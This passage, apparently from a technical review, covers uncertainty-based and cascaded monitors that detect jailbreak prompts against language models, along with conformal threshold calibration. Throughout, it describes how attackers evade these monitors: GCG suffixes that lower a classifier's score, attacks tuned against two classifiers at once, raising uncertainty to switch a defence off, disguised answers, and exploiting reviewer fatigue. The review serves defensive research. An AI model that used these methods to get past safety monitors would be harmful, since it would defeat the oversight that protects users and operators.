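On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7%. They used about a hundredth of the computation of methods that sample repeatedly. The headline results do not include a separate figure for attacks designed against the probe.

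### Low uncertainty as the warning

*LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) treats low uncertainty, rather than high, as a sign that a prompt is harmful. The method alters a prompt in several ways, has the protected model answer each version, and compares the answers. The uncertainty score *U* is one minus the answers' average similarity, so similar answers mean low uncertainty.

The method then steers the model towards a refusal. Beforehand, the defender takes 26 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and an unsafe answer, and records how often each token occurs near the start of the two kinds of answer. Call these probabilities *P*⁺ for refusals and *P*⁻ for unsafe answers. For the first three tokens of a new answer, LightDefense multiplies each candidate token's probability by (*P*⁺/*P*⁻)^α and rescales. The strength α depends on uncertainty:

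α = 0 if *U* > 0.6, and α = 4*e*^(0.6 − *U*) otherwise.

If the answers have an average similarity of 0.3, *U* is 0.7 and the defence does nothing. If the average is 0.7, *U* is 0.3 and α is 5.4.

The strength, α, works mostly as a switch, although Yang and colleagues describe it as adaptive. It jumps from zero to 4 as uncertainty falls past 0.6, and it never exceeds 7.3. A strength of 4 is already large. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "Sorry" 10%. Suppose also that "Sorry" is three times as common in refusals as in unsafe answers, and "Sure" is three times as common in unsafe answers as in refusals. At α = 4, the probability of "Sorry" rises to 99.9%.

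Yang and colleagues tested LightDefense against five existing attacks on Vicuna-7b and Llama2-7b-chat. On Vicuna, it reduced the attacks' success rates from 83–100% to 0–2%. Llama 2 already resisted most of the attacks, and LightDefense reduced the remaining successes to zero. On XSTest, Vicuna answered 96.2% of harmless prompts with the defence and 97.8% without it. When the defence's strength was fixed, Vicuna answered 62.2%, so the uncertainty score prevents most of the unnecessary refusals that a fixed strength causes.

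The paper describes one of the attacks, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), as adaptive. GCG uses a model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a request. The main experiments don't test a version of GCG that also tries to raise LightDefense's uncertainty score above 0.6, which would switch off the defence.

LightDefense and SENTRY seem to contradict each other partly because they measure different things. A model can give similar answers to altered versions of a prompt while being unsure of individual words. SENTRY's results also vary by model. On Vicuna, its scores for jailbreaks were slightly lower than for harmless prompts, in line with LightDefense's rule, while on Llama 2 they were three times as high. A defender therefore has to test, on the model being protected, whether high or low uncertainty indicates an attack.

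### Comparing a prompt with harmless look-alikes

Long or complicated prompts may raise entropy whether or not they are harmful. To control for this, *MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with "mirrors", harmless prompts of similar length and grammar. A fine-tuned language model writes the mirrors, and GPT-4o checks that they meet the requirements.

The comparison uses attention entropy. As a model processes a token, it distributes attention over the tokens in its input, with weights that sum to one. Putting these weights into the entropy formula in place of the probabilities shows how widely the model spreads its attention. If *H*(*x*) is this entropy for a text *x*, *p* is the prompt, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are two mirrors, the method computes

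*R* = |*H*(*m*₁) − *H*(*m*₂)| / |*H*(*p*) − *H*(*m*₁)|.

A harmless prompt should differ from a mirror about as much as two mirrors differ from each other, so dividing the difference between the mirrors by the difference between the prompt and a mirror should give a ratio near 1. If the mirrors have entropies of 2.0 and 2.1, a prompt at 2.11 has a ratio of 0.91 and passes the threshold of 0.8. A prompt at 2.5 has a ratio of 0.2, so the system simplifies it and asks follow-up questions until the ratio rises above the threshold. The ratio can be unstable when the mirrors are very similar. In this example, a harmless prompt at 2.2 would have a ratio of 0.5 and fail.

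In tests by Pu and colleagues, MirrorShield reduced the average success rate of ten existing attacks from 31.5% to 0.6% on Llama 2, from 73.4% to 3.6% on Vicuna and from 72.7% to 2.2% on Mistral. None of the attacks was designed to evade MirrorShield. In a separate test on Llama 2, with 100 harmless prompts and 100 attacks, it classified 97% correctly at a threshold of 0.80 but only 75% at 0.90. An operator would therefore have to set the threshold carefully for each model. The mirrors also have to match the prompt closely. When Pu and colleagues dropped the length requirement, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence.

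### When two monitors disagree

An attack optimised against one monitor may leave another unaffected. Leong tested this on 100 harmful prompts, using GCG to find a 20-token suffix for each that lowered its score from a DeBERTa classifier. With the suffixes added, 49 prompts scored below the 0.5 threshold, including two that had already done so without them.

Leong then scored the 49 prompts with a second classifier and raised an alarm when the two scores differed by more than they did on 95% of clean prompts. With Llama Guard 3 as the second classifier, the alarm flagged 37 of the 49. It flagged only 6 when random suffixes of the same length replaced the optimised ones, so it was responding to more than strange text. Pairs of classifiers that did not include DeBERTa showed no significant difference between optimised and random suffixes, as one would expect if the attack had changed only the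 score of DeBERTa, its target.

Text-Moderation flagged 46 of the 49 even though it is from the same family as DeBERTa, so a different architecture was not necessary. Text-Moderation and Llama Guard together flagged 48, but using both also raises the number of false alarms, and Leong did not adjust for this. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when GPT-4o-mini scored a prompt at 0.5 or more and DeBERTa scored it lower, caught 41 of the 49 and flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

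These results are for an attacker who ignores the second classifier. Leong also tested an attacker with full access to both classifiers, who tried to lower the average of their scores. On 11 of 20 prompts, both scores ended below 0.5. Some of those prompts had scored below 0.5 before the attack, and the attacker succeeded on 6 of the 13 that both classifiers had originally flagged. The experiment shows that disagreement can disappear when an attacker optimises against both classifiers. However, it used two versions of a larger DeBERTa model from the same training run, so it does not show how far detection would fall for the pair with Llama Guard.

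Another attacker tried to lower the target's score *f*_A while keeping it close to the second classifier's score *f*_B. The search minimised

*L* = *f*_A + λ(*f*_B − *f*_A)².

If the second classifier's score stays at 1 and the target's score is *g* lower, the loss is 1 − *g* + λ*g*², which is smallest at *g* = 1/(2λ). At λ = 2 this gap is 0.25, so the target's score should stall at 0.75, still above the threshold. On the first pair of classifiers, 14 of 20 attempts failed, and in 9 of those the target's score ended between 0.745 and 0.758.

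On a second pair, however, only 3 of 10 attempts failed. The stall also depends on the attacker's choice of objective. A smaller λ can avoid it, although the gap between the scores may then be large enough to raise an alarm. An attacker who can lower both scores avoids both problems.

### Unusual prompts and attacks

Many of these methods treat unusual text as a sign of attack. The simplest version is a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −ln *p* over the tokens, so a text whose tokens each had probability 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10.

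Perplexity filters stop garbled attacks but miss fluent ones. In the LightDefense experiments on Vicuna, a filter reduced GCG's success rate from 100% to zero but had no effect on the other four attacks, which still succeeded 83% to 100% of the time. In the MirrorShield experiments, the filter stopped GCG completely on all three models but did not change the success rates of the other nine attacks.

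Harmless prompts can also look suspicious. Leong's DeBERTa classifier scored as unsafe 62% of the creative-writing prompts in a collection meant to represent harmless traffic. *TERM* (2026) describes a defence guided by attention entropy and reports that this entropy fluctuates on harmless prompts too. The defence therefore uses entropy to control how strongly it intervenes, rather than to classify the prompt.

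Because attacks are rare, most unusual prompts can be harmless even when few harmless prompts look unusual. This problem can go unnoticed in tests where only the attacks are unusual. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied scores that predict harmfulness from a model's internal activity. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, for example in base64 (which rewrites text as letters, digits and symbols), their score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple measure of character entropy, which used no language model, reached at least 0.997. When they encoded the harmless prompts as well, their score's AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level.

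SENTRY's evaluation has the same weakness. Its jailbreaks contained disguises such as inserted random words, and most of the protected models faced the same combination of disguises. The harmless prompts had none, so high entropy may partly reflect the disguise. A fairer test would add the same disguises to harmless questions.

### Attempted and successful attacks

A detector may recognise attacks that the protected model would have refused anyway and miss the ones that work. Entropy studies do not always separate these two kinds of attack. For example, *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses entropy in a model's middle layers to detect jailbreak attempts, but does not establish whether each attempt would have succeeded.

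Luo and colleagues disguised each of 100 harmful requests with one of five kinds of jailbreak and recorded whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer. The disguises raised the number of harmful answers from 5 to 27. The researchers had trained an internal score to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it still did so with an AUROC of 0.803. Among the disguised harmful prompts, however, successful jailbreaks tended to score as less harmful than failed ones, with a randomly chosen success scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure only 22% of the time.

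In practice, this meant that most of the attacks the filter blocked would have failed without it. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. It still reduced harm, stopping about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have.

One possible explanation is that a disguise weakens the internal features used to compute the score while also making the model more likely to comply, though Luo and colleagues offer this kind of explanation only as a hypothesis. Successful attacks ranked significantly below failed ones in six of the nine combinations of score and protected model, and significantly above them in none. Results for Mistral as the protected model were mostly near chance. Automated judges, which often disagreed with one another, supplied all the outcome labels.

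The same internal features can predict whether an attack succeeds if a classifier is trained on labels that record success. One such classifier separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.930 on requests absent from its training data. Its AUROC fell to 0.875 on unfamiliar kinds of disguise and to 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreaks.

Luo and colleagues studied harmfulness scores, so their result does not show that entropy also ranks successful attacks too low. In SENTRY's tests, successful attacks scored high on most models, but nearly all the jailbreaks on those models succeeded, so there were few failures to compare them with. The high AUROC of Yigit and colleagues' probes measures how well they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which Luo and colleagues' score also did well.

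## Passing uncertain prompts to a stronger check

A monitor's score may be too weak to justify blocking a prompt but still justify checking it more closely. Deferring the prompt to a larger guard model or a person takes time and money, so it makes sense only where acting on the score alone would, on average, do more harm than the added delay and expense.

### Allow, block or defer

Suppose that a missed attack causes a loss of 100, a wrongly blocked prompt a loss of 5 and a review a loss of 1, all in the same unit, and that the reviewer is always right. If *p* is the probability that a prompt is an attack, the expected losses are as follows.

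| Action | Expected cost | Cost when *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100*p* | 5 |
| Block | 5(1 − *p*) | 4.75 |
| Defer | 1 | 1 |

Allowing a prompt has a lower expected loss than deferring it when 100*p* < 1, which means *p* is below 0.01. Blocking has a lower expected loss than deferring when 5(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* is above 0.80. The operator should therefore allow prompts with *p* below 0.01, block those with *p* above 0.80 and defer the rest. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, a 2025 paper on the general theory, applies the same principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss to any number of reviewers.

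If a missed attack costs *M*, a wrong block *B* and a review *r*, the operator should defer prompts whose probability of being an attack is between *r*/*M* and 1 − *r*/*B*. This range narrows as the review cost rises. With *M* = 100 and *B* = 5, it runs from 0.04 to 0.20 at a review cost of 4. At a review cost of 4.76 the limits meet at 0.048, and deferral is no longer worthwhile for any prompt. The operator is then left with a single threshold, the ordinary one for someone who considers a missed attack 20 times as bad as a wrong block.

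The band of deferred scores need not be centred on 0.5. With the original costs, a defence that deferred only scores from 0.3 to 0.7 would allow a prompt scored 0.2, at an expected cost of 20, compared with 1 for deferring it.

### When the score is wrong

These limits are correct only if the monitor's scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose an overconfident monitor reports log odds twice as large as they should be. It scores a prompt at 0.005, so the system allows it, but the real chance of an attack is 6.6%. Allowing the prompt has an expected loss of 6.6, compared with 1 for a review. A prompt that scores 0.90 has a 75% chance of being an attack, so blocking it has an expected loss of 1.25. Overconfidence causes most of its harm among prompts with low scores. For this monitor, the correct limits on the reported score are about 0.0001 and 0.94.

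An underconfident monitor wastes reviews instead. If its log odds are half as large as they should be, it gives a prompt with a 0.1% chance of being an attack a score of 3% and sends it to the reviewer, although the expected loss from allowing it is only 0.1. *UniGuard* likewise notes that overconfident errors let harm through while underconfidence overloads the review queue, so its training method penalises overconfidence more heavily. Every public guard model in its tests had a calibration error above 30% on at least one unfamiliar kind of input.

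An operator with labelled prompts can avoid relying on calibration by trying many pairs of limits and keeping the cheapest pair. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which studies when a simpler model can replace an expensive one, recommends recalibrating scores but does not require it. It concludes that how much work the simpler model can take over depends mainly on how well the scores rank cases. For a monitor, this means that no pair of limits will help much if attacks and harmless prompts are mixed together at every score.

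Deferral also requires scores that vary. The reasoning guard model in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* gave nearly all its scores at zero or one, so it would almost never defer a prompt. The label-only guard model in the same comparison is a better candidate, with a calibration error of 4.3% that temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

### When the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer who makes mistakes adds their cost to every deferral. If the reviewer misses a share *m* of attacks and wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless prompts, deferring costs

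1 + 100*mp* + 5*f*(1 − *p*).

The limits move as the reviewer gets worse.

| Reviewer | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| Misses 10% of attacks, blocks 10% of harmless prompts | 0.017 | 0.24 |
| Misses 30% of attacks, blocks 10% of harmless prompts | 0.021 | 0.10 |

The upper limit falls steeply because each attack that the reviewer lets through costs 100. With the second reviewer in the table, deferring a prompt at *p* = 0.5 costs 6.25 on average, while blocking it costs 2.5. An operator should also measure the reviewer's error rates on deferred prompts, which are likely to be harder than average for it too.

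When the reviewer is a person, the system's reliability depends on the review process rather than on a larger model's accuracy, as *READY or Not* (2026) notes of AI agents in companies. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that most research on deferral assumes the reviewer's error rate is constant, whereas people tire, and it lists reviewer fatigue as something an attacker could exploit. An attacker might send hundreds of doubtful but harmless prompts before the real attack. If this raised the reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 30%, the operator should lower the blocking threshold from 0.24 to 0.10, but an operator who had not noticed the fatigue would keep deferring prompts that score between the two.

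### Cascades

A cascade is a sequence of monitors in which a first monitor that uses little compute screens every prompt and passes on those it cannot clear. If the first stage uses *c*₁ units of compute per prompt, the second uses *c*₂, and a share *e* of prompts reaches the second, the average compute per prompt is *c*₁ + *ec*₂. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on 10% of prompts, the cascade uses 43% as much compute as running the second stage on every prompt.

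Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flagged prompt goes to another check instead of being refused. In the earlier example of a million prompts that include 1,000 attacks, a first stage that flags 99% of the attacks and 10% of the harmless prompts would flag 99,900 harmless prompts, too many for any service to block. If the second stage then blocks 95% of the attacks it receives and 1% of the harmless prompts, the cascade stops about 940 attacks and blocks 999 harmless prompts, an overall false positive rate of 0.1%.

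That calculation requires the second stage's error rate on prompts the first stage has already flagged. These prompts look more suspicious than ordinary ones, so the rate may well be higher than in a test on ordinary traffic. At an error rate of 5%, the cascade would reject 4,995 harmless prompts.

The ten attacks that the first stage clears never reach the second, so the cascade can stop at most 990 of the 1,000, even if its second stage is perfect. An adaptive attacker can make this loss much larger. If a disguise gets 60% of attacks past the first stage, the cascade can stop at most 40%. Leong's optimised attacks, with scores of about 0.01, were close to the point where the cost rule no longer sends prompts for review.

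### A probe backed by Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests a cascade with a lower and an upper limit on a probe's score. The probe uses the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade accepts the probe's classification when the score is below the lower limit or above the upper one, and sends the prompts in between to a Gemini model with instructions for classifying them.

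Kramár and colleagues compared systems by a weighted average of their error rates on several datasets, in which false positives on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. A missed attack can still be worse than a wrong block, because these weights apply to rates rather than to individual errors. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and the penalty is 100 for a missed attack and 5 for a wrong block. The average penalty per prompt is then about 0.1 times the false negative rate plus 5 times the false positive rate. The false positive rate matters 50 times as much because harmless prompts are so common.

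The chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had 2.04%. A cascade that deferred about 8% of the prompts to Flash did better than either. The two monitors make different mistakes, which probably helps. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks hidden in stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%.

The cascade performed worse when it deferred more prompts than the optimum, as expected with a reviewer that makes mistakes. However, the error bars are wide and overlap at most settings, and the researchers compared settings on the test data itself. They also say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

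### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published the most detailed test of a cascade against human attackers. Its Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", written rules on permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes three successors to the original design, all aimed at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

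The previous system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers got past the first by scattering a request through harmless text, and past the second by having the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers look innocent to anyone who has not read the prompt. Such attacks also make the protected model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The variation worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

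The first successor is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the answer as the model generates it. It costs 50% more to run than the last-generation pair. The second successor is a two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers. Anthropic fine-tuned the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first stage is about a third of its size and cost. The first stage's threshold is low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage.

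The two-stage version reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. Much of this reduction came from updating the second-stage classifier, which would have reduced compute by a factor of three on its own. The first stage, which runs on everything, accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

The production version therefore replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's activations. The probe needs thousands of times less compute than a small external classifier because the model has already computed the activations. It gives a new score at every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 for that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight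 to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, and averaged its log odds over 16 tokens so that no single word could trigger an alarm.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, the probe almost matched the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers.

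When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the production version runs an external classifier and combines the log odds of both:

*z* = 0.55 *z*ₚ + 0.45 *z*꜀,

where *z*ₚ comes from the probe and *z*꜀ from the classifier. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, or a probability of 0.44. The second stage can overrule the first, but it has to be fairly confident to do so.

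Anthropic ran this version on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a trial that did not affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. About one escalated exchange in 110 would have led to a refusal, so the probe could raise many false alarms without inconveniencing many users.

For all four systems, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, strategies that work across a whole set of forbidden questions. Its main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. An attack counted if it obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's.

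| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

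Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, but no attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Four such attacks succeeded against the last-generation system and one against the exchange classifier.

The two-stage system clearly uses less computation, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the last-generation system's rate. The campaigns also differed in their rewards, half of their target questions, and the Claude models being protected.

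Bounty programmes can also miss jailbreaks that more skilled attackers would find. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage version give answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues thank three outside organisations for red-teaming various versions of the system, but they report no separate expert results for the production version.

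These cascades are uncertainty-aware only in a limited sense. They gather more evidence when the first stage does not clear an exchange, but they do not measure uncertainty separately from the score. Each first stage has one threshold and escalates everything above it, so an exchange scored as almost certainly harmful gets the same second check as a borderline one. The cost rule comes close to this arrangement when the second check is accurate and has a very low cost. If a review cost 0.01 instead of 1, the operator would block without review only above 0.998.

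### Routing with calibrated scores

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* applies the idea more directly by sending only uncertain inputs to the larger guard model. After calibration, a cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guard model to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy and cost 55% less than using the larger model alone. If cost is proportional to model size, running the small model on every input accounts for 25% of the larger model's cost and deferrals account for the remaining 20%, so the cascade deferred about one input in five.

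A small drop in accuracy can mean many more missed harmful inputs. On a test set where 10% of inputs are harmful, a cascade could miss an extra tenth of the harmful inputs and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. The share of inputs deferred would also change in real traffic, where obvious cases are probably more common than in benchmarks.

When the small model is uncertain, the large one will not necessarily do better, because both may find the same prompt difficult. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore train a separate router to pick out the hard prompts that need the large model. They observe that the small model handles many inputs reliably and that only a small fraction need the large one. Like a first stage, the router can still mistake a disguised attack for an easy prompt, and the attack will then never reach the large model.

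### Computing more terms for ambiguous prompts

A cascade can also run inside a single monitor. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built truncated polynomial classifiers, which start as a linear probe and add more complicated terms only when the prompt is ambiguous. If **z** is the list of activations for a prompt, averaged over its tokens, the log odds of harm after *n* terms are

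*s*ₙ = *w*₀ + **w**·**z** + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (**u**ₖᵣ·**z**)ᵏ, with *k* running from 2 to *n*.

The first two parts are the linear probe. The term with *k* = 2 captures how pairs of activations together indicate harm, the term with *k* = 3 does this for triples, and so on up to *k* = 5. Training adds one term at a time and freezes the earlier ones, so that the classifier works even if it stops after an early term.

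After each term, the method converts the log odds into a probability and stops if this lies outside the range from τ to 1 − τ. For example, if τ = 0.1, the range is 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose the linear probe gives a prompt log odds of 0.8, or a probability of 0.69. This is inside the range, so the method adds the second term. If that adds 0.9 to the log odds, the probability rises to 0.85, which is still inside the range. If the third term adds 0.8, the probability reaches 0.92, and the method classifies the prompt as harmful without computing the last two terms.

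Oldfield and colleagues trained these classifiers on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, using activations from four language models. Stopping early often gave about the same F1 score as computing all five terms, and used only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. Stopping early could lose little, though, because all five terms together improved the F1 score by only 0.04 to 1.35 points. Gains were larger for some kinds of harm, and accuracy rose by almost 10 points on prompts about private information or social stereotypes.

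Performance varied on other datasets. On ToxicChat, the full polynomial wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts and the linear probe 12.5%. On OpenAI's moderation data, the rates were 32.0% and 32.6%, partly because the two datasets define harmful prompts differently. Adding terms did not always help. No attacker in these experiments adapted to the classifier. Such an attacker would only need to make the linear probe confident that a prompt is harmless, since the method would then stop before using the more powerful terms. The range from τ to 1 − τ is also symmetrical, which suits an operator only if flagging a harmless prompt is about as bad as missing a harmful one.

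### Thresholds that depend on the context

The costs in the three-way rule differ between uses. If a missed attack is twice as harmful in a medical service as elsewhere, the lower limit should fall from 0.01 to 0.005. Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, let the threshold depend on the subject and the user:

τ = τ₀ + α × sensitivity − β × trust.

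Here τ₀ is a base threshold, sensitivity depends on the subject, and trust reflects the user's record. A high score means that an answer is acceptable, so a higher threshold is stricter. The base safety threshold is 0.80. Medical questions raise it by 0.15 to 0.95, and creative writing lowers it by 0.10 to 0.70. A trusted user gets a lower threshold, so an attacker could gain by behaving well at first.

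Five detectors examine safety, the model's confidence, the limits of its knowledge, the suitability of its tone, and repetition. The system withholds the answer if any of the first four scores falls below its threshold or if the answer is too similar to earlier ones. To save time, a four-level cascade starts with keyword checks and runs all five detectors only on harder cases. The average delay was 42.8 milliseconds with the cascade and 118.3 without it. The paper's formula predicts 4.3 milliseconds, a tenth of the measured delay.

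Sharma and colleagues compared these thresholds with a version that fixed them all at 0.6. Recall, the share of unsafe prompts caught, rose from 80% with the fixed thresholds to 98% with these, while the number of false positives fell from 15 to 3. The false positive rate fell from 15% to 2% on medical prompts and from 25% to 3% on creative writing prompts.

The medical result is hard to reconcile with the formula. A system that withholds answers scoring below 0.95 also withholds every answer scoring below 0.6, so the stricter setting should have produced at least as many false positives as the fixed one, unless trust in the user lowered the threshold a great deal. Either the improvement has some other cause, or the system does not work as described.

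In its strict mode, the system caught every unsafe prompt in a set of 600, with a precision of 50%. If half of those prompts were unsafe, a system that blocked everything would have had the same results. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated jailbreaks in harmless-sounding language can evade detection. A cascade that starts with keyword checks may accept such prompts before running its more careful detectors.

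## Thresholds with statistical guarantees

An operator can also set a threshold by conformal calibration, which does not treat the monitor's scores as probabilities. It ranks the scores of held-out prompts and takes a threshold from the ranking, so that an error rate stays below a chosen limit. The method comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. It works with any monitor, even a badly overconfident one, and with a limited number of calibration prompts. However, it assumes that the new prompt and the calibration prompts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, and attackers have good reason to break this assumption.

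### A threshold from ranks

Split conformal calibration, the simplest version, uses calibration prompts that played no part in training the monitor. To keep the false positive rate at or below α, the operator scores *n* harmless prompts, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold at the *k*-th smallest, where

*k* = (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.

The monitor flags any new prompt that scores above this threshold. With 199 harmless prompts and a 5% limit, *k* is 0.95 × 200 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score.

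To see why this works, we can add one new harmless prompt to the 199 and assume that no two scores are equal. If the 200 prompts are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The monitor flags it only if at least 190 of the others score lower, so its rank must be 191 or higher. Ten of the 200 ranks qualify, so the chance of a false positive is 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only lower this chance, because a prompt that scores exactly at the threshold passes.

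The formula uses *n* + 1 because the new prompt is ranked along with the *n* calibration prompts. With 100 calibration prompts, the formula sets the threshold at the 96th smallest score. Five of the new prompt's 101 possible ranks lie above it, so the false positive rate is just under 5%. Five of the 100 calibration scores lie above the 95th smallest, but using that score as the threshold would put six of the new prompt's possible ranks above it and raise the rate to 5.9%.

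A low limit on false alarms requires a large calibration set. The highest available threshold is the largest of the *n* calibration scores, and a new harmless prompt exceeds it with probability 1/(*n* + 1). *ConfGuard* (2026), which applies the method to a monitor for industrial maintenance agents, therefore gives a minimum of 1/α − 1 calibration cases, or 19 for a 5% limit. In the earlier example of a million prompts, about half the alarms were real at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A limit that low needs at least 999 harmless calibration prompts.

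### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses the same ranking as a number for each prompt. For a new prompt with score *s*,

*p* = (1 + number of calibration prompts scoring *s* or more) / (*n* + 1).

If three of 199 harmless prompts score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 4/200, or 0.02. Flagging every prompt with *p* ≤ α gives the same verdicts as the threshold. At most 2% of harmless prompts would get a p-value of 0.02 or lower. The chance that a prompt with this p-value is harmless also depends on how common attacks are, so it is not necessarily 2%.

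Tied scores are a problem for guard models such as the reasoning model that put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. If 20 of the 199 harmless prompts score exactly 1, the 190th smallest score is also 1, and no prompt can exceed it. The monitor then flags nothing, which keeps it within its 5% limit on false positives. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), which uses p-values to check whether a service is running the model it claims to run, breaks ties at random. In this example, random tie-breaking would flag about 48% of the prompts that score 1. The false positive rate would be exactly 5%, but the same prompt could be flagged on one attempt and allowed on the next.

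### Limits on average loss

Some errors are worse than others, and an operator may want to limit the average harm instead of the number of mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has a maximum and never grows as the system becomes more cautious. If *L*ᵢ(*t*) is the loss on calibration case *i* at threshold *t*, and *B* is the largest possible loss, the operator chooses the highest threshold for which

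(*L*₁(*t*) + … + *L*ₙ(*t*) + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose the calibration cases are 999 attacks, each miss counts as a loss of 1, and the limit on average loss is 1%. The rule requires (misses + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01, so the monitor may miss at most nine of the 999. The added 1 treats the new attack as a miss.

The proof resembles the one for ranks. Take all 1,000 attacks, including the new one, and let *t*\* be the highest threshold at which their average loss is at most 1%. Under exchangeability, the new attack is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss at *t*\* is at most 1%. The operator cannot calculate *t*\* without knowing the new attack's loss. But the rule assigns that attack the worst possible loss, so the operator's threshold is never higher than *t*\*. Lowering the threshold never adds misses, so the expected loss at the operator's threshold is also at most 1%.

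Losses can also be fractions. A missed attack might count as 1 if it obtains complete instructions and 0.2 if it obtains a vague outline. If the calibration losses may total nine, the monitor could miss five attacks of the first kind and 20 of the second.

A loss that counts both missed attacks and wrongly blocked prompts violates the requirement that caution never increases the loss, because lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but blocks more harmless prompts. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss violates this requirement, its expected value can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Their workaround assigns each setting the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one. For a monitor, the strictest setting blocks everything, so every harmless prompt would count as wrongly blocked at every setting. In practice, the operator has to limit one kind of error and accept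 whatever happens to the other.

### What the guarantee covers

The 5% false positive rate in the first example is an average over both calibration sets and new prompts. An operator has only one calibration set, so the actual rate may be higher or lower. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives this variation from the same ranks. With 199 independent calibration prompts, the rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Nearly half of such calibration sets give a rate above 5%, and about one in 20 gives a rate above 7.8%. With 1,999 prompts, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points.

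Angelopoulos and colleagues observed similar variation on medical images. They set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a model missed and split their data at random 1,000 times. The miss rate averaged 9.87% across the splits, but its standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the limit.

An operator who wants assurance about the specific calibration set in use needs more data. For a 1% limit on misses, the rule for averages can work with as few as 99 attacks if the monitor misses none. To be 95% confident that the monitor's real miss rate is below 1%, the operator needs 299 attacks with no misses.

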